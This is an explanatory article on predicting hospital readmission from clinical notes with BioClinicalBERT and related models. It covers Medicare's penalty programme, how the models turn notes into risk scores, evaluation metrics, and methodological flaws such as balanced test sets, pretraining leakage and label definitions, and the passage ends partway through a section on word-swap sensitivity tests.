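# Predicting readmission and hospital admission from clinical notes with BioClinicalBERT: known failures and their consequences

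## How a clinical note becomes a risk score

BioClinicalBERT is a small, openly available language model for clinical text. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues trained it on notes from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital and described it in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019). The released model does not predict patient outcomes, so researchers first have to train it further on notes with known outcomes. It can then estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, the chance that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, or that someone who has just arrived at an emergency department will need to be admitted.

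### Why hospitals want the estimate

Readmission is common and expensive. *Characteristics Of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions, 2016-2020* (Jiang and Hensche, 2023) reports 3.85 million readmissions in the United States in 2020, or 13.9 for every 100 hospital stays, a rate that had barely changed since 2016. The rate was 17.0 among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Readmissions cost an average of $16,300, against $14,500 for the first stay. *Overview of Clinical Conditions With Frequent and Costly Hospital Readmissions by Payer* (Weiss and Jiang, 2021) puts the cost of Medicare patients' readmissions in 2018 at $35.5 billion. It also shows that rates varied widely by diagnosis, with about 23% of adults readmitted after a stay for heart failure and 36% after one for sickle cell disease. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises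 Congress on Medicare, reported a rate of 15.4% for 2024. That figure adjusts for how ill the patients were and leaves out those in private Medicare plans, so it does not show a fall from 17.0.

Hospitals have a more direct reason to care, because since October 2012 Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to those with too many readmissions. The regulation, eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, defines a readmission as an admission to the same or another covered hospital within 30 days of discharge. According to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the programme's measures count unplanned returns for any diagnosis, but only if the first stay was for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass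 surgery, or planned hip or knee replacement.

For each of the six, CMS divides the hospital's risk-adjusted readmissions by the number it would expect for that hospital's patients. It then compares this ratio with the median ratio of a peer group. The peers, as CMS describes them, are hospitals with a similar share of patients who have both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In simplified form, the calculation is:

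excess payments = sum over conditions of (base payment × admissions × (hospital's ratio − peer median)) × a budget-balancing factor

payment factor = the larger of 0.97 and 1 − (excess payments / payments for all discharges)

Suppose a hospital treated 200 patients for heart failure at a base payment of $10,000 each. Its ratio was 1.05 against a peer median of 1.00, and it had no excess for other conditions. If the budget-balancing factor is 1, its excess payments are $100,000. If its base payments for all discharges were $50 million, Medicare deducts 0.2% from the base payment for every fee-for-service stay in the year, including stays unrelated to heart failure. The floor of 0.97 limits the deduction to 3%.

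Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reported that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, face a payment cut in the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, up from 78% the year before. A hospital can be penalized without being unusually bad. MedPAC's *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) explained that the share was high in 2017 because above-average readmissions in any one of six conditions were enough for a penalty. Most of the cuts are small. In the 2026 fiscal year, 70.1% of hospitals faced a penalty below 1%, according to Becker's Hospital Review, in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*.

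The programme's 2027 penalties are the first to include data on patients in Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private plans, and they cover two years of data instead of three. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) added a seventh measure, readmission after sepsis, which will count towards penalties from fiscal 2030. This is a large addition, since in Weiss and Jiang's 2018 data about 214,000 Medicare readmissions followed a first stay for bloodstream infection, more than for any other diagnosis.

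Hospitals use a risk score to decide which patients get follow-up care, such as help with the discharge plan, a phone call in the first week at home or an early clinic appointment. The score is useful because hospitals usually cannot give this care to everyone, but any reduction in readmissions has to come from the care itself.

The score fits that purpose imperfectly, because follow-up may not prevent a likely readmission. Jiang and Hensche write that most readmissions are necessary, though a significant portion may be preventable, but Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath cite an estimate that 76% are avoidable. The training labels record only whether the patient came back, not whether the readmission could have been prevented.

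### Two models with nearly the same name

Papers on this subject often confuse BioClinicalBERT with ClinicalBERT, which Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (*ClinicalBERT*, 2020) built specifically to predict readmission. The two are easy to confuse because Alsentzer and colleagues, who released BioClinicalBERT, worked at the same time and on the same notes as Huang's group, and both groups named their code repositories "clinicalBERT". Alsentzer and colleagues also named another of their models "Clinical BERT". In their paper, they call BioClinicalBERT "Clinical BioBERT" and "Bio+Clinical BERT".

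Both models descend from BERT, a general language model that Google researchers trained on books and Wikipedia. Both were then trained further on MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. The database covers 58,976 admissions of 38,597 patients and contains 2,083,180 notes. These range from nursing entries to discharge summaries, which summarize a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next.

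| | BioClinicalBERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | BioBERT, a BERT further trained on biomedical papers | BERT |
| Clinical text | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes of all types | MIMIC-III notes, without the test admissions in the readmission experiments |
| Longest passage in clinical pretraining | 128 tokens | 128 tokens, then 512 |
| Original tests | Inference between sentences, finding medical terms, finding names to remove | 30-day readmission |
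| Readmission predictor included | No | Yes |

Alsentzer and colleagues did not hold any notes back from pretraining. They judged the effect negligible because their own tests used only a small part of MIMIC. Pretraining on every note is a bigger problem for a researcher who fine-tunes BioClinicalBERT for readmission on MIMIC-III, because the model has already been trained on the text of all the test notes, although not on the outcomes. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues split the admissions into five parts and kept the test part out of pretraining.

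BERT-type models learn a separate set of numbers for each token position in a passage. BioClinicalBERT's clinical pretraining used passages of at most 128 tokens, so its numbers for positions 129 to 512 come unchanged from BioBERT. Fine-tuning can adjust them, but only using the available labelled examples.

### From text to probability

The software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "pain" is one token, but a rare drug name may become four or five. The software then puts a classification marker in front and turns every token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Each vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and the segment of text it belongs to. The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Many discharge summaries are longer,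 and the full notes of a hospital stay nearly always are.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, twelve attention mechanisms let every token's vector draw on the others. A mechanism multiplies each vector by learned weights to get a query, a key and a value, and computes

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The closer one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. The softmax makes the shares add up to 1. In "denies chest pain", for example, the vector for "pain" can take in information from "denies", which a simple count of words would miss.

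Training sets all the weights in these layers in two stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the software hides 15% of the tokens and adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting them. Given "the patient was extubated and transferred to the ___", a model trained on enough hospital notes will favour "floor". On MIMIC-III, Huang and colleagues' model filled in 85.7% of hidden tokens correctly, against 49.5% for the original BERT. They also trained it to judge whether one passage follows another. Neither task requires labelled notes or involves readmission.

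Pretraining is the stage that takes the most computing time. Alsentzer and colleagues estimated that their whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor, and gave that as their reason for releasing the result. For the same reason, many later studies start from BioClinicalBERT instead of training their own model.

The second stage, fine-tuning, does need labels. Huang and colleagues took MIMIC-III admissions, left out newborns and patients who died in hospital, and labelled an admission 1 if the patient returned unexpectedly within 30 days and 0 otherwise. This gave 2,963 positive and 42,358 negative labels. The positive share, 6.5%, is less than half the national rate, probably in part because Medicare counts a return to any covered hospital, while MIMIC-III covers only one. If a patient was readmitted to a different Boston hospital after a week, the original admission is still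 labelled 0.

To get a prediction, the model uses the final vector of the classification marker, h, which by now depends on the whole passage. In the published equation the probability of readmission is

P = σ(Wh), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

W is a set of weights that turns the 768 numbers into a single number z, and the sigmoid function σ converts z to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of −2 gives about 0.12 and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. The paper's appendix describes a larger classifier that has three layers of weights in place of W and also ends in a sigmoid. Fine-tuning adjusts W and the rest of the model together to make the known outcomes as probable as possible. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who returned, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave 0.9 and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

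BioClinicalBERT also needs this stage before it can score patients. Each research group carries it out on its own notes with its own labels, so there is no single BioClinicalBERT readmission model. Two studies that report results for "BioClinicalBERT" start from the same model but may differ in every later step.

### Long records

Because of the 512-token limit, a long record has to go through the model in pieces, and each piece gets its own probability. Huang and colleagues combine them with this rule:

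P(readmission) = (Pmax + Pmean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here n is the number of pieces, Pmax the highest of their probabilities, Pmean the average, and c a constant, which the group set to 2 after trying values on validation data. The rule combines the maximum and the average because each has a weakness when used alone. Many pieces contain nothing about readmission, so a plain average would obscure the one that does. With the maximum, one badly scored piece would decide the result, and such an error becomes more likely as the number of pieces grows. The rule therefore gives the average more weight in longer records. With c = 2, the maximum has a weight of 2/(n + 2), which is a half for two pieces and a sixth for ten. Huang and colleagues report that the rule did 3 to 8% better than averaging.

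It has an odd consequence. Take a record in which one piece scores 0.8 and every other piece 0.1.

- With two pieces, the average is 0.45 and n/c is 1, so the result is (0.8 + 0.45) / 2, or about 0.63.
- With ten pieces, the average is 0.17 and n/c is 5, so the result is (0.8 + 0.85) / 6, or about 0.28.

The same alarming passage appears in both records, but it counts for much less in the longer one. That is reasonable if the extra eight pieces are evidence of low risk, but if they are routine nursing entries, the patient's score has fallen because the staff wrote more. The second case is worrying because patients with long and complicated stays tend to have the longest records.

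The rule also cannot connect a diagnosis in the first piece with a stopped medicine in the fourth, because attention works only within a piece. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Anyone who fine-tunes BioClinicalBERT on long notes must also either combine pieces or discard text.

A discharge summary is the most informative single document, but a doctor may write it after the patient has gone home, when it is too late to change the discharge plan. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested their model on notes from the first two or three days of a stay.

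### From score to flag, and how to judge it

To help a nurse decide which patients to call for follow-up, the hospital picks a cut-off, and the software flags every patient whose score is above it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, describe the complete process for their model, NYUTron. It has the same architecture and size as BioClinicalBERT, but they trained it from scratch on 7.25 million notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. Their software scores the discharge note when the physician signs it. To compare the model with physicians, they chose the cut-off on validation data, records kept apart from training and testing. Choosing it on the test records would have made the model look better than it was.

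The usual measures of such a model are easiest to understand with a small example. The ten patients below are invented, and three of them returned within 30 days.

| Patient | Score | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | No |
| C | 0.50 | Yes |
| D | 0.40 | No |
| E | 0.30 | No |
| F | 0.25 | Yes |
| G | 0.20 | No |
| H | 0.15 | No |
| I | 0.10 | No |
| J | 0.05 | No |

**Precision and recall.** With a cut-off of 0.35, the software flags A, B, C and D. Two of the four returned, so precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 50%. Recall, the share of returning patients whom the software flags, is two out of three, or 67%. A cut-off of 0.22 would also catch F and raise recall to 100%, but it would require six calls instead of four. Huang and colleagues worried that staff would learn to ignore alarms, so they fixed precision at 80% and reported recall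 at that level. In this example, the same requirement would allow the software to flag only A, and recall would drop to 33%. ClinicalBERT's recall on discharge summaries was about 24%.

**AUROC**, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The table has three patients who returned and seven who did not, which makes 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. A scores higher than all seven patients who did not return, C higher than six and F higher than four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

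**AUPRC** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the list and average the precision at each returning patient. Here the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/6 at F, which averages to 0.72. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, which is 0.30 here.

That dependence on frequency matters when comparing studies. Suppose we add two exact copies of each patient who stayed home. Now 3 of 24 patients return, or 12.5%, close to the national rate. The AUROC is still 0.81, and recall at the 0.35 cut-off is still 67%. But the same model now flags eight patients to find the same two, so precision falls from 50% to 25%, and the AUPRC falls from 0.72 to 0.55. A test set with an unusually high share of readmissions will therefore make flags look more trustworthy than they would be on a ward.

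**Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with scores near 0.2, about 20% should return. One can check this by sorting patients into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with the share who returned. The top five patients in the table have an average score of 0.52, and 40% of them returned; the bottom five average 0.15, and 20% returned. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.12 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.085. Ten patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is the same for larger samples.

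A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC and AUPRC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But the average predicted risk would be about 17%, although 30% of the patients returned, and the cut-off of 0.35 would flag only patient A. A hospital that uses a fixed cut-off, or plans staffing from predicted numbers, needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

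A model that does well in testing may fail later if it relies on a *spurious feature*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the patient's risk. For example, if a ward with many returning patients uses its own discharge template, the template's standard phrases can raise the score of any patient whose doctor uses it.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the patients, notes or practices a model was trained on and those it is used on. BioClinicalBERT had a small case of it from the start, because placeholders replace patients' names in its pretraining notes from MIMIC-III, while notes in a working hospital contain real names. Alsentzer and colleagues tested the model on two tasks of finding names and other identifying details in notes with realistic invented names. It scored slightly lower than BioBERT, which had no clinical training: 92.5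 against 93.0 on one task and 94.7 against 94.8 on the other. The researchers attributed this to the placeholders, which gave sentences with names a nearly constant form in pretraining that the test notes lacked.

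## Accuracy on past records, and what the scores hide

BioClinicalBERT comes without a readmission predictor, so this section starts with ClinicalBERT, which has one. Huang and colleagues posted the ClinicalBERT paper in April 2019 and last revised it in November 2020. The model's scores on discharge summaries were lower in the revised version than in the original.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at 80% precision |
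|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 2019 | 0.768 | 0.747 | 0.255 |
| ClinicalBERT, 2020 revision | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.242 |
| Recurrent network, 2019 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.223 |
| Word counts, 2019 | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.217 |

The two comparison models are older methods. The word-count model applies logistic regression to counts of 5,000 words in each summary. The recurrent network processes the words in order, in both directions. In 2019 ClinicalBERT's AUROC was 0.074 higher than the network's, but its revised score is only 0.020 above the network's 2019 score. Its lead in recall was uncertain from the start, because the 2019 scores are averages over five rounds with different test admissions, and ClinicalBERT's recall had a standard deviation of 0.113 between rounds, about three times its lead.

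Huang and colleagues also tested notes from early in the stay, because a prediction at discharge may come too late. *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes* (2017) reports that doctors wrote 40% of the discharge notes in its data after the patient left. In the 2019 version, ClinicalBERT's AUROC was 0.673 with notes from up to 48 hours after admission and 0.674 with notes from up to 72 hours. The simpler models scored between 0.648 and 0.656. The notes were dated but had no time of day, so the "48-hour" notes cover somewhere between 24 and 48 hours. Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises as notes accumulate, but a third day of notes raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC by 0.001. At 80% precision, the model identified about 17% of the patients who came back from their early notes.

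### A test set that is half readmissions

An AUPRC of 0.70 is hard to believe for this cohort. Only 6.5% of the admissions led to a readmission, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.065, and a model with an AUROC of 0.71 ranks patients only moderately well. Huang and colleagues write that they subsampled the negative labels to balance the positive ones, but they do not say whether they did so in the test set.

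The group's code suggests that the test set had equal numbers of admissions with and without a readmission. *ClinicalBERT Deep Learning Predicting Hospital Readmission Using Transformer*, a notebook that another programmer adapted from that code and ran in January 2020, contains the preprocessing steps. It randomly samples as many admissions without a readmission as there are with one, before splitting the data into training, validation and test sets. With 2,963 readmissions, the test set has about 297 admissions of each kind.

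The published AUROC and AUPRC also suggest that about half the test patients were readmitted, rather than 6.5%. Suppose the model's scores for readmitted patients and for the others follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.714. The AUPRC would then be about 0.70 if half the patients were readmitted, which is almost exactly the published figure, and about 0.16 if 6.5% were.

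The precision needs the same correction. A precision of 80% means four correct flags for every false one. The balanced test set has one non-returning patient for each returning patient, but the full cohort has 42,358 / 2,963, or 14.3. The same cut-off would therefore produce 14.3 false flags for every four correct ones, which is a precision of 4 / 18.3, or 22%. In general,

precision = (f × recall) / (f × recall + (1 − f) × false-positive rate)

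where f is the share of patients who return. For ClinicalBERT, the false-positive rate is 0.242 / 4, or about 6%. Out of 10,000 discharges at the cohort's own frequency:

- 654 patients return, and the software flags 158 of them.
- 9,346 patients do not return, and the software flags 565 of them.

A nurse who expected one call in five to be unnecessary would find that almost four in five were, and 496 returning patients would get no call. At the national readmission rate of 13.9%, precision would be 39%. Huang and colleagues chose 80% precision to protect staff from alarm fatigue, but the model probably cannot reach it in the full cohort. Under the bell-curve assumption, even a cut-off that caught only one returning patient in a hundred would have a precision of about 44%.

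Balanced training also distorts the scores. A model trained on equal numbers of both outcomes will tend to give an average patient a score near 0.5, although the true risk in this cohort is 6.5%. By the same arithmetic as above, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a risk of about 22%. A hospital can correct for this by rescaling the scores. If it used them without rescaling, it would greatly overestimate how many patients would be readmitted.

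### Test notes in the pretraining data

The drop from 0.768 to 0.714 probably came from a change in how Huang and colleagues separated the test data from the pretraining data. In the 2019 version, they pretrained ClinicalBERT on 100,000 notes drawn at random from MIMIC-III and did not mention setting the test admissions aside. They later announced on their code page that they had updated the results "using the correct pretraining test splitting method".

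This overlap gives the model no labels, but it can still help, because the model may represent notes it has trained on better than a new patient's notes. The pretraining notes can also include some from the readmission itself, in which a doctor may well mention the earlier stay. It is uncertain how much of the 0.054 comes from the overlap, because the reported cohort size also changed between the versions.

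The problem is hard to fix for BioClinicalBERT because it was pretrained on nearly all of MIMIC-III. Switching to MIMIC-IV, the successor database from the same hospital, removes only part of the overlap, because MIMIC-IV begins in 2008 and MIMIC-III ends in 2012.

In *Hospital readmission prediction with long clinical notes*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Nurmahomed (2022) pretrained ClinicalBERT again from the original BERT to avoid the leak. The new model's AUROC was well below the published 0.714. It fell between the thesis's worst score, 0.58 for a network that averages word vectors, and its best, 0.65 for a recurrent network. Nurmahomed also used different pretraining notes and settings, so the leak may not be the reason for the lower score.

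The random split in the 2020 notebook is another possible source of leakage. It assigns admissions to training or test without keeping each patient's admissions together. Anyone with a readmission has at least two stays in the database, so one summary may be in the training set and the next in the test set. Summaries repeat much of a patient's history, so a model could score the second one partly by its resemblance to the first.

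### Deaths, newborns and planned returns

The 2019 version of the ClinicalBERT paper describes removing 5,854 admissions that ended in death and 7,863 admissions of newborns. It then reports 2,963 positive and 48,150 negative labels. These add up to 51,113, which is the full 58,976 admissions minus only the newborns, so the count appears to include the patients who died. The revision reports 42,358 negatives, which is 5,792 fewer and close to the number of deaths excluding newborns. The 2020 notebook removes both groups, so the first version may simply have printed the wrong count.

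If such patients do stay in, they make the task look easier. A patient who died in hospital cannot return, so the label is always 0, and the discharge summary usually records the death. Suppose 12% of the negative cases are deaths (5,792 of 48,150) and the model ranks all of them below every returning patient. An AUROC of 0.714 among the survivors then becomes

0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.714 = 0.75

with no better prediction for anyone who went home. Newborns probably have a similar effect, since most of them, as Huang and colleagues note, have some tests and then go back to routine care.

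Jiang and colleagues, who tested BioClinicalBERT on MIMIC-III alongside NYUTron, list no exclusions for death or birth. They used 52,726 discharge notes, while Huang and colleagues' final cohort had 45,321 admissions. If Jiang's group used one note per admission, at least 7,400 of their notes came from stays that Huang's group had left out.

The two groups also define readmission differently. Huang and colleagues exclude scheduled returns, so the notebook skips elective admissions and looks for the next unscheduled one. Jiang and colleagues count any later encounter within 30 days. Including planned returns can raise the AUROC because discharge notes often say that the patient will be back, for instance for the next round of chemotherapy. The model then predicts returns that are already scheduled, which follow-up calls are not meant to prevent. In NYUTron's later live trial, 39 of 100 correctly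 flagged readmissions were planned.

Both groups took their labels from MIMIC-III, which contains only hospital stays that included intensive care. A patient who came back two weeks later and went to an ordinary ward therefore counts as not readmitted. MIMIC-IV also covers stays without intensive care. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (Najafi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a readmission rate of 20.1% there, three times the rate in MIMIC-III. That figure includes planned returns, but the paper describes most of the returns as emergency or urgent. Many of the patients labelled as not readmitted in MIMIC-III probably did come back.

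Excluding patients who die in hospital still leaves those who die at home after discharge. Someone who dies at home a week after discharge, without being readmitted, gets the same label as someone who recovered. Training on these labels can lead a model to give low scores to some of the sickest patients.

### BioClinicalBERT and NYUTron on the same notes

Jiang and colleagues tested how much local training NYUTron needs at an unfamiliar hospital by fine-tuning it and BioClinicalBERT on samples of the MIMIC-III notes. They repeated each run with five random seeds and reported the median AUROC. Only 6% of the notes had a readmission label, so even large samples contained few readmissions.

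| Notes for fine-tuning | Readmissions among them (approx.) | BioClinicalBERT | NYUTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.536 | 0.572 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| 42,180 | 2,500 | 0.632 | 0.670 |

With 100 training notes, including perhaps six readmissions, the two models were about equal. With 1,000, BioClinicalBERT was barely better than guessing, so a hospital that can label only a few hundred stays can expect very little from it.

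NYUTron did better with 10,000 labelled notes than BioClinicalBERT did with all 42,180, even though BioClinicalBERT's pretraining included these notes. NYUTron's pretraining notes came from another city and covered all departments, with patients' names left in. Two possible reasons for NYUTron's better results, which the experiment does not separate, are the amount of pretraining text and the length of the passages. NYUTron's pretraining notes contain 4.1 billion words, and it trained on full passages of 512 tokens, while BioClinicalBERT's clinical pretraining stopped at 128.

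BioClinicalBERT's 0.632 is also far below the 0.714 that Huang and colleagues reported for a very similar model on notes from the same database. Chance explains only part of this gap, since Jiang's test set had about 5,270 notes and some 316 readmissions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.03 in either direction. Using five seeds does not reduce that margin if, as seems likely, the seeds changed only the fine-tuning and not the test notes.

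The rest must come from how each group prepared its data and trained its model. Huang's group fed in the whole summary, in pieces of 318 words, while Jiang's group cut their own hospitals' notes off at 512 tokens and probably did the same here. Huang's group trained ClinicalBERT on equal numbers of both outcomes, in a single pass. Jiang's group trained BioClinicalBERT for ten passes, which carries a greater risk of memorising the notes. They describe no balancing, so the training data would have had about 16 negative notes for each positive one. The labels differ too, although deaths and planned returns should, if anything, have made Jiang's version of the task easier. The missing text is the most plausible cause, but confirming that would take an experiment that varies one of these choices at a time.

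### How much of the note reaches the model

The cut at 512 tokens removes most of a typical discharge note. Jiang and colleagues equate 512 tokens with about 400 words. Their labelled NYU notes contain 487 million words in 506,740 notes, an average of 962 words, so NYUTron uses roughly the first 40% of an average note. MIMIC-III summaries average 1,457 tokens by Nurmahomed's count. They open with dates, allergies, the main complaint and the history of the illness. The medicines and instructions for going home come near the end, so a model that stops at token 512 will usually miss them.

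To measure how shortening notes affects accuracy, Jiang and colleagues took NYU notes of at least 400 words, cut them to 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and tested NYUTron on each version with the labels unchanged. The AUROC rose with every increase in length. They concluded that a model that could process longer notes would do better still. That is plausible, but they tested nothing beyond 400 words, so we don't know how much the remaining text would help. NYUTron was also trained mostly on longer notes, which may explain part of the lower score at 100 words.

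Nurmahomed tested the idea more directly with Longformer, which can process much longer passages because each token attends mainly to its neighbours. The thesis compared versions with limits of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Longformer beat the retrained ClinicalBERT on two of three measures, but the recurrent network, which has no length limit, matched or beat it on all three. Access to the whole note evidently does not guarantee a good prediction. The data included fewer than 3,000 readmissions, which may be too few for a larger model to learn which distant passages matter.

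Note length can also be a clue in itself. According to a comment in the 2020 notebook, patients who return usually have longer notes. To even out the number of pieces, the code adds 400 non-readmitted admissions to the training set, but it doesn't adjust the test set in this way.

### Six physicians and 20 summaries

Jiang and colleagues also compared NYUTron with six physicians of different seniority. Each physician judged the same 20 discharge summaries, 11 from patients who returned within 30 days and nine from patients who did not. The median physician identified 50% of the returning patients, and NYUTron 82%. Both wrongly flagged 11% of the patients who did not return.

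NYUTron caught nine of 11 readmissions and the median physician five or six, with one false alarm each. Nine out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%, so the test cannot establish that the model is better than doctors, and the paper claims only that it was competitive on small samples. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 77.8% for the model and 62.8% for the physicians. The physicians' score fits their counts, but the model's counts would give it 85.7%. The paper reports medians, which may explain the mismatch.

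The test also differed from work on a ward in ways that affect both NYUTron's results and the physicians'. More than half of the 20 patients returned, so NYUTron's flags had a precision of 90%. At the national readmission rate, the same error rates would give a precision of 54%. The summaries came from the same years as the training notes, which makes prediction easier than it would be with notes from a later period. The physicians had only the summary, while a doctor who discharges a patient has also met them and may know whether anyone is at home to help.

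### Structured records and other language models

A hospital could use the coded part of the record instead of the notes. Najafi and colleagues tried this on 422,622 adult admissions in MIMIC-IV, using diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results, prescriptions and administrative details. They mapped the codes to broader medical categories so that, for example, two forms of type 2 diabetes count as related. They left out patients who died in hospital and kept each patient's admissions together when splitting the data. Their best model, a set of decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.743.

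In the same study, Najafi and colleagues tested BioClinicalBERT on very short texts, the titles of diagnosis and procedure codes. They gave the resulting vectors to the decision trees in place of the medical categories. On one fixed test set, this scored 0.736, against 0.741 with the categories and 0.740 with both. They report the advantage of the categories as statistically significant, but their significance test gives a gain of 0.028, more than five times the difference between the reported scores. For logistic regression, the test even shows a gain where the scores show a loss. It is safer to call the result a tie. Administrative and demographic details, such as age, insurance, length of stay and type of admission, accounted for most of the performance, scoring 0.699 on their own.

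Najafi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Almeida, Moreno and Barata in which adding BioClinicalBERT's vectors for discharge summaries to structured data raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.727. The gain is modest, but both scores come from the same set of patients. The 0.743 from structured data does not disprove this gain, because Almeida's cohort was different and contained only the 303,571 admissions with a discharge summary. Najafi's group therefore describe their model as competitive with note-based models but do not claim that it is better. They did not test their categories together with notes.

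At NYU, notes had a larger advantage over a much simpler baseline. On discharge notes from the second half of 2021, NYUTron's AUROC was 0.799. LACE, a standard readmission score, uses length of stay, acuity of the admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Decision trees given those four inputs reached about 0.745, and trees given word frequencies did even worse. But LACE is a weak baseline, and the study did not include a comparison with the full coded record.

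Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned several other language models on the NYU notes, although not BioClinicalBERT. One, pretrained on University of Florida clinical notes, scored 0.801, the same as NYUTron. Models with no clinical pretraining scored 0.024 to 0.032 lower. The choice of pretraining mattered most when labels were scarce. NYUTron needed 10,000 labelled notes to reach about 0.75, while a model with no pretraining needed 100,000. NYUTron was ahead of the Florida model with 1,000 labelled notes, but not with the full set. For a hospital with plenty of its own labelled stays, it therefore seems to matter little whose clinical notes the model was pretrained on.

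### Which scores are comparable

| Model | Test records | Returns that count | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 2020 revision | MIMIC-III, half readmitted | Unplanned | 0.714 | Huang and colleagues |
| ClinicalBERT, pretrained again | MIMIC-III | Unplanned | 0.58 to 0.65 | Nurmahomed |
| BioClinicalBERT | MIMIC-III, 6% readmitted | Any | 0.632 | Jiang and colleagues |
| NYUTron | The same notes | Any | 0.670 | Jiang and colleagues |
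| NYUTron | NYU notes, June to December 2021 | Any | 0.799 | Jiang and colleagues |
| BioClinicalBERT on code titles | MIMIC-IV, 20% readmitted | Any | 0.736 | Najafi and colleagues |
| Medical categories | The same admissions | Any | 0.741 | Najafi and colleagues |

Only two pairs in this table can be compared directly: BioClinicalBERT with NYUTron on MIMIC-III, and code titles with medical categories on MIMIC-IV. In each pair, the same researchers tested both models on the same patients with the same labels. Across studies, AUROC also depends on which patients each study included and which returns to hospital it counted.

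AUPRC and precision depend on the share of positive cases in the test set, so they can't be compared directly between studies where that share differs. Najafi and colleagues' best model had a higher AUROC than ClinicalBERT but a lower AUPRC, 0.441 compared with 0.701. Guessing would have given an AUPRC of 0.20 on their test set and 0.50 on ClinicalBERT's.

NYUTron appears in the table twice, with an AUROC of 0.799 on NYU notes and 0.670 on notes from Boston. It was trained on far more labelled notes at NYU, and the patients and records were different. The gap of 0.13 is more than three times the difference between NYUTron and BioClinicalBERT on the Boston notes.

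## Which words the score depends on

Two models can have nearly the same AUROC even when their scores depend on different words. A score that depends on the layout of the medicine list is more likely to go wrong when a hospital changes its template than one that depends on a mention of dementia. In *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022) replaced single words in discharge notes and measured how much BioClinicalBERT's readmission score changed.

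The group, which shares members with the NYUTron group, used 52,725 labelled notes from MIMIC-III, of which about 6% preceded a readmission. They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on 70% of the notes, kept 15% for validation and tested on the rest. For comparison, they built a simpler model that ignores word order. It represents each note by the tf-idf value of every word. This value rises with the word's frequency in the note and falls with the number of notes that contain it. XGBoost, which builds decision trees, turns these values into a score.

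The simpler model was slightly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.715 against BioClinicalBERT's 0.700 and an AUPRC of 0.134 against 0.122. BioClinicalBERT's AUROC is well above the 0.632 that Jiang and colleagues later reported for it, apparently on the same set of notes. Cao's group gave the rare readmissions more weight in training and kept the version from the fifth pass through the data, which may partly explain their higher score.

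### Swapping one word at a time

Cao and colleagues define the sensitivity of a model to a word as

sensitivity(word) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f(x) is the model's score for a note and f(x′) its score after a replacement for the word's first occurrence. The average covers every note that contains the word and 15 replacements, five of each kind:

- a token drawn at random from BioClinicalBERT's vocabulary
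- one of the five most frequent tokens in the notes that contain the word
- one of the five words to which BioClinicalBERT, before fine-tuning, gives the highest probability in that position.

Suppose a note that mentions dementia has a score of 0.30, and three replacements for "dementia" change it to 0.26, 0.31 and 0.24. The changes are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.06, so the average for this note is 0.037.

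Swapping a word for a random token often turns the sentence into nonsense, so the score may move because the text is odd, not because the mention of dementia is gone. Swapping in a likely word keeps the sentence readable, but the new word may be a near-synonym that removes little information. The published scores pool all three kinds of swap, so a reader cannot separate these effects.

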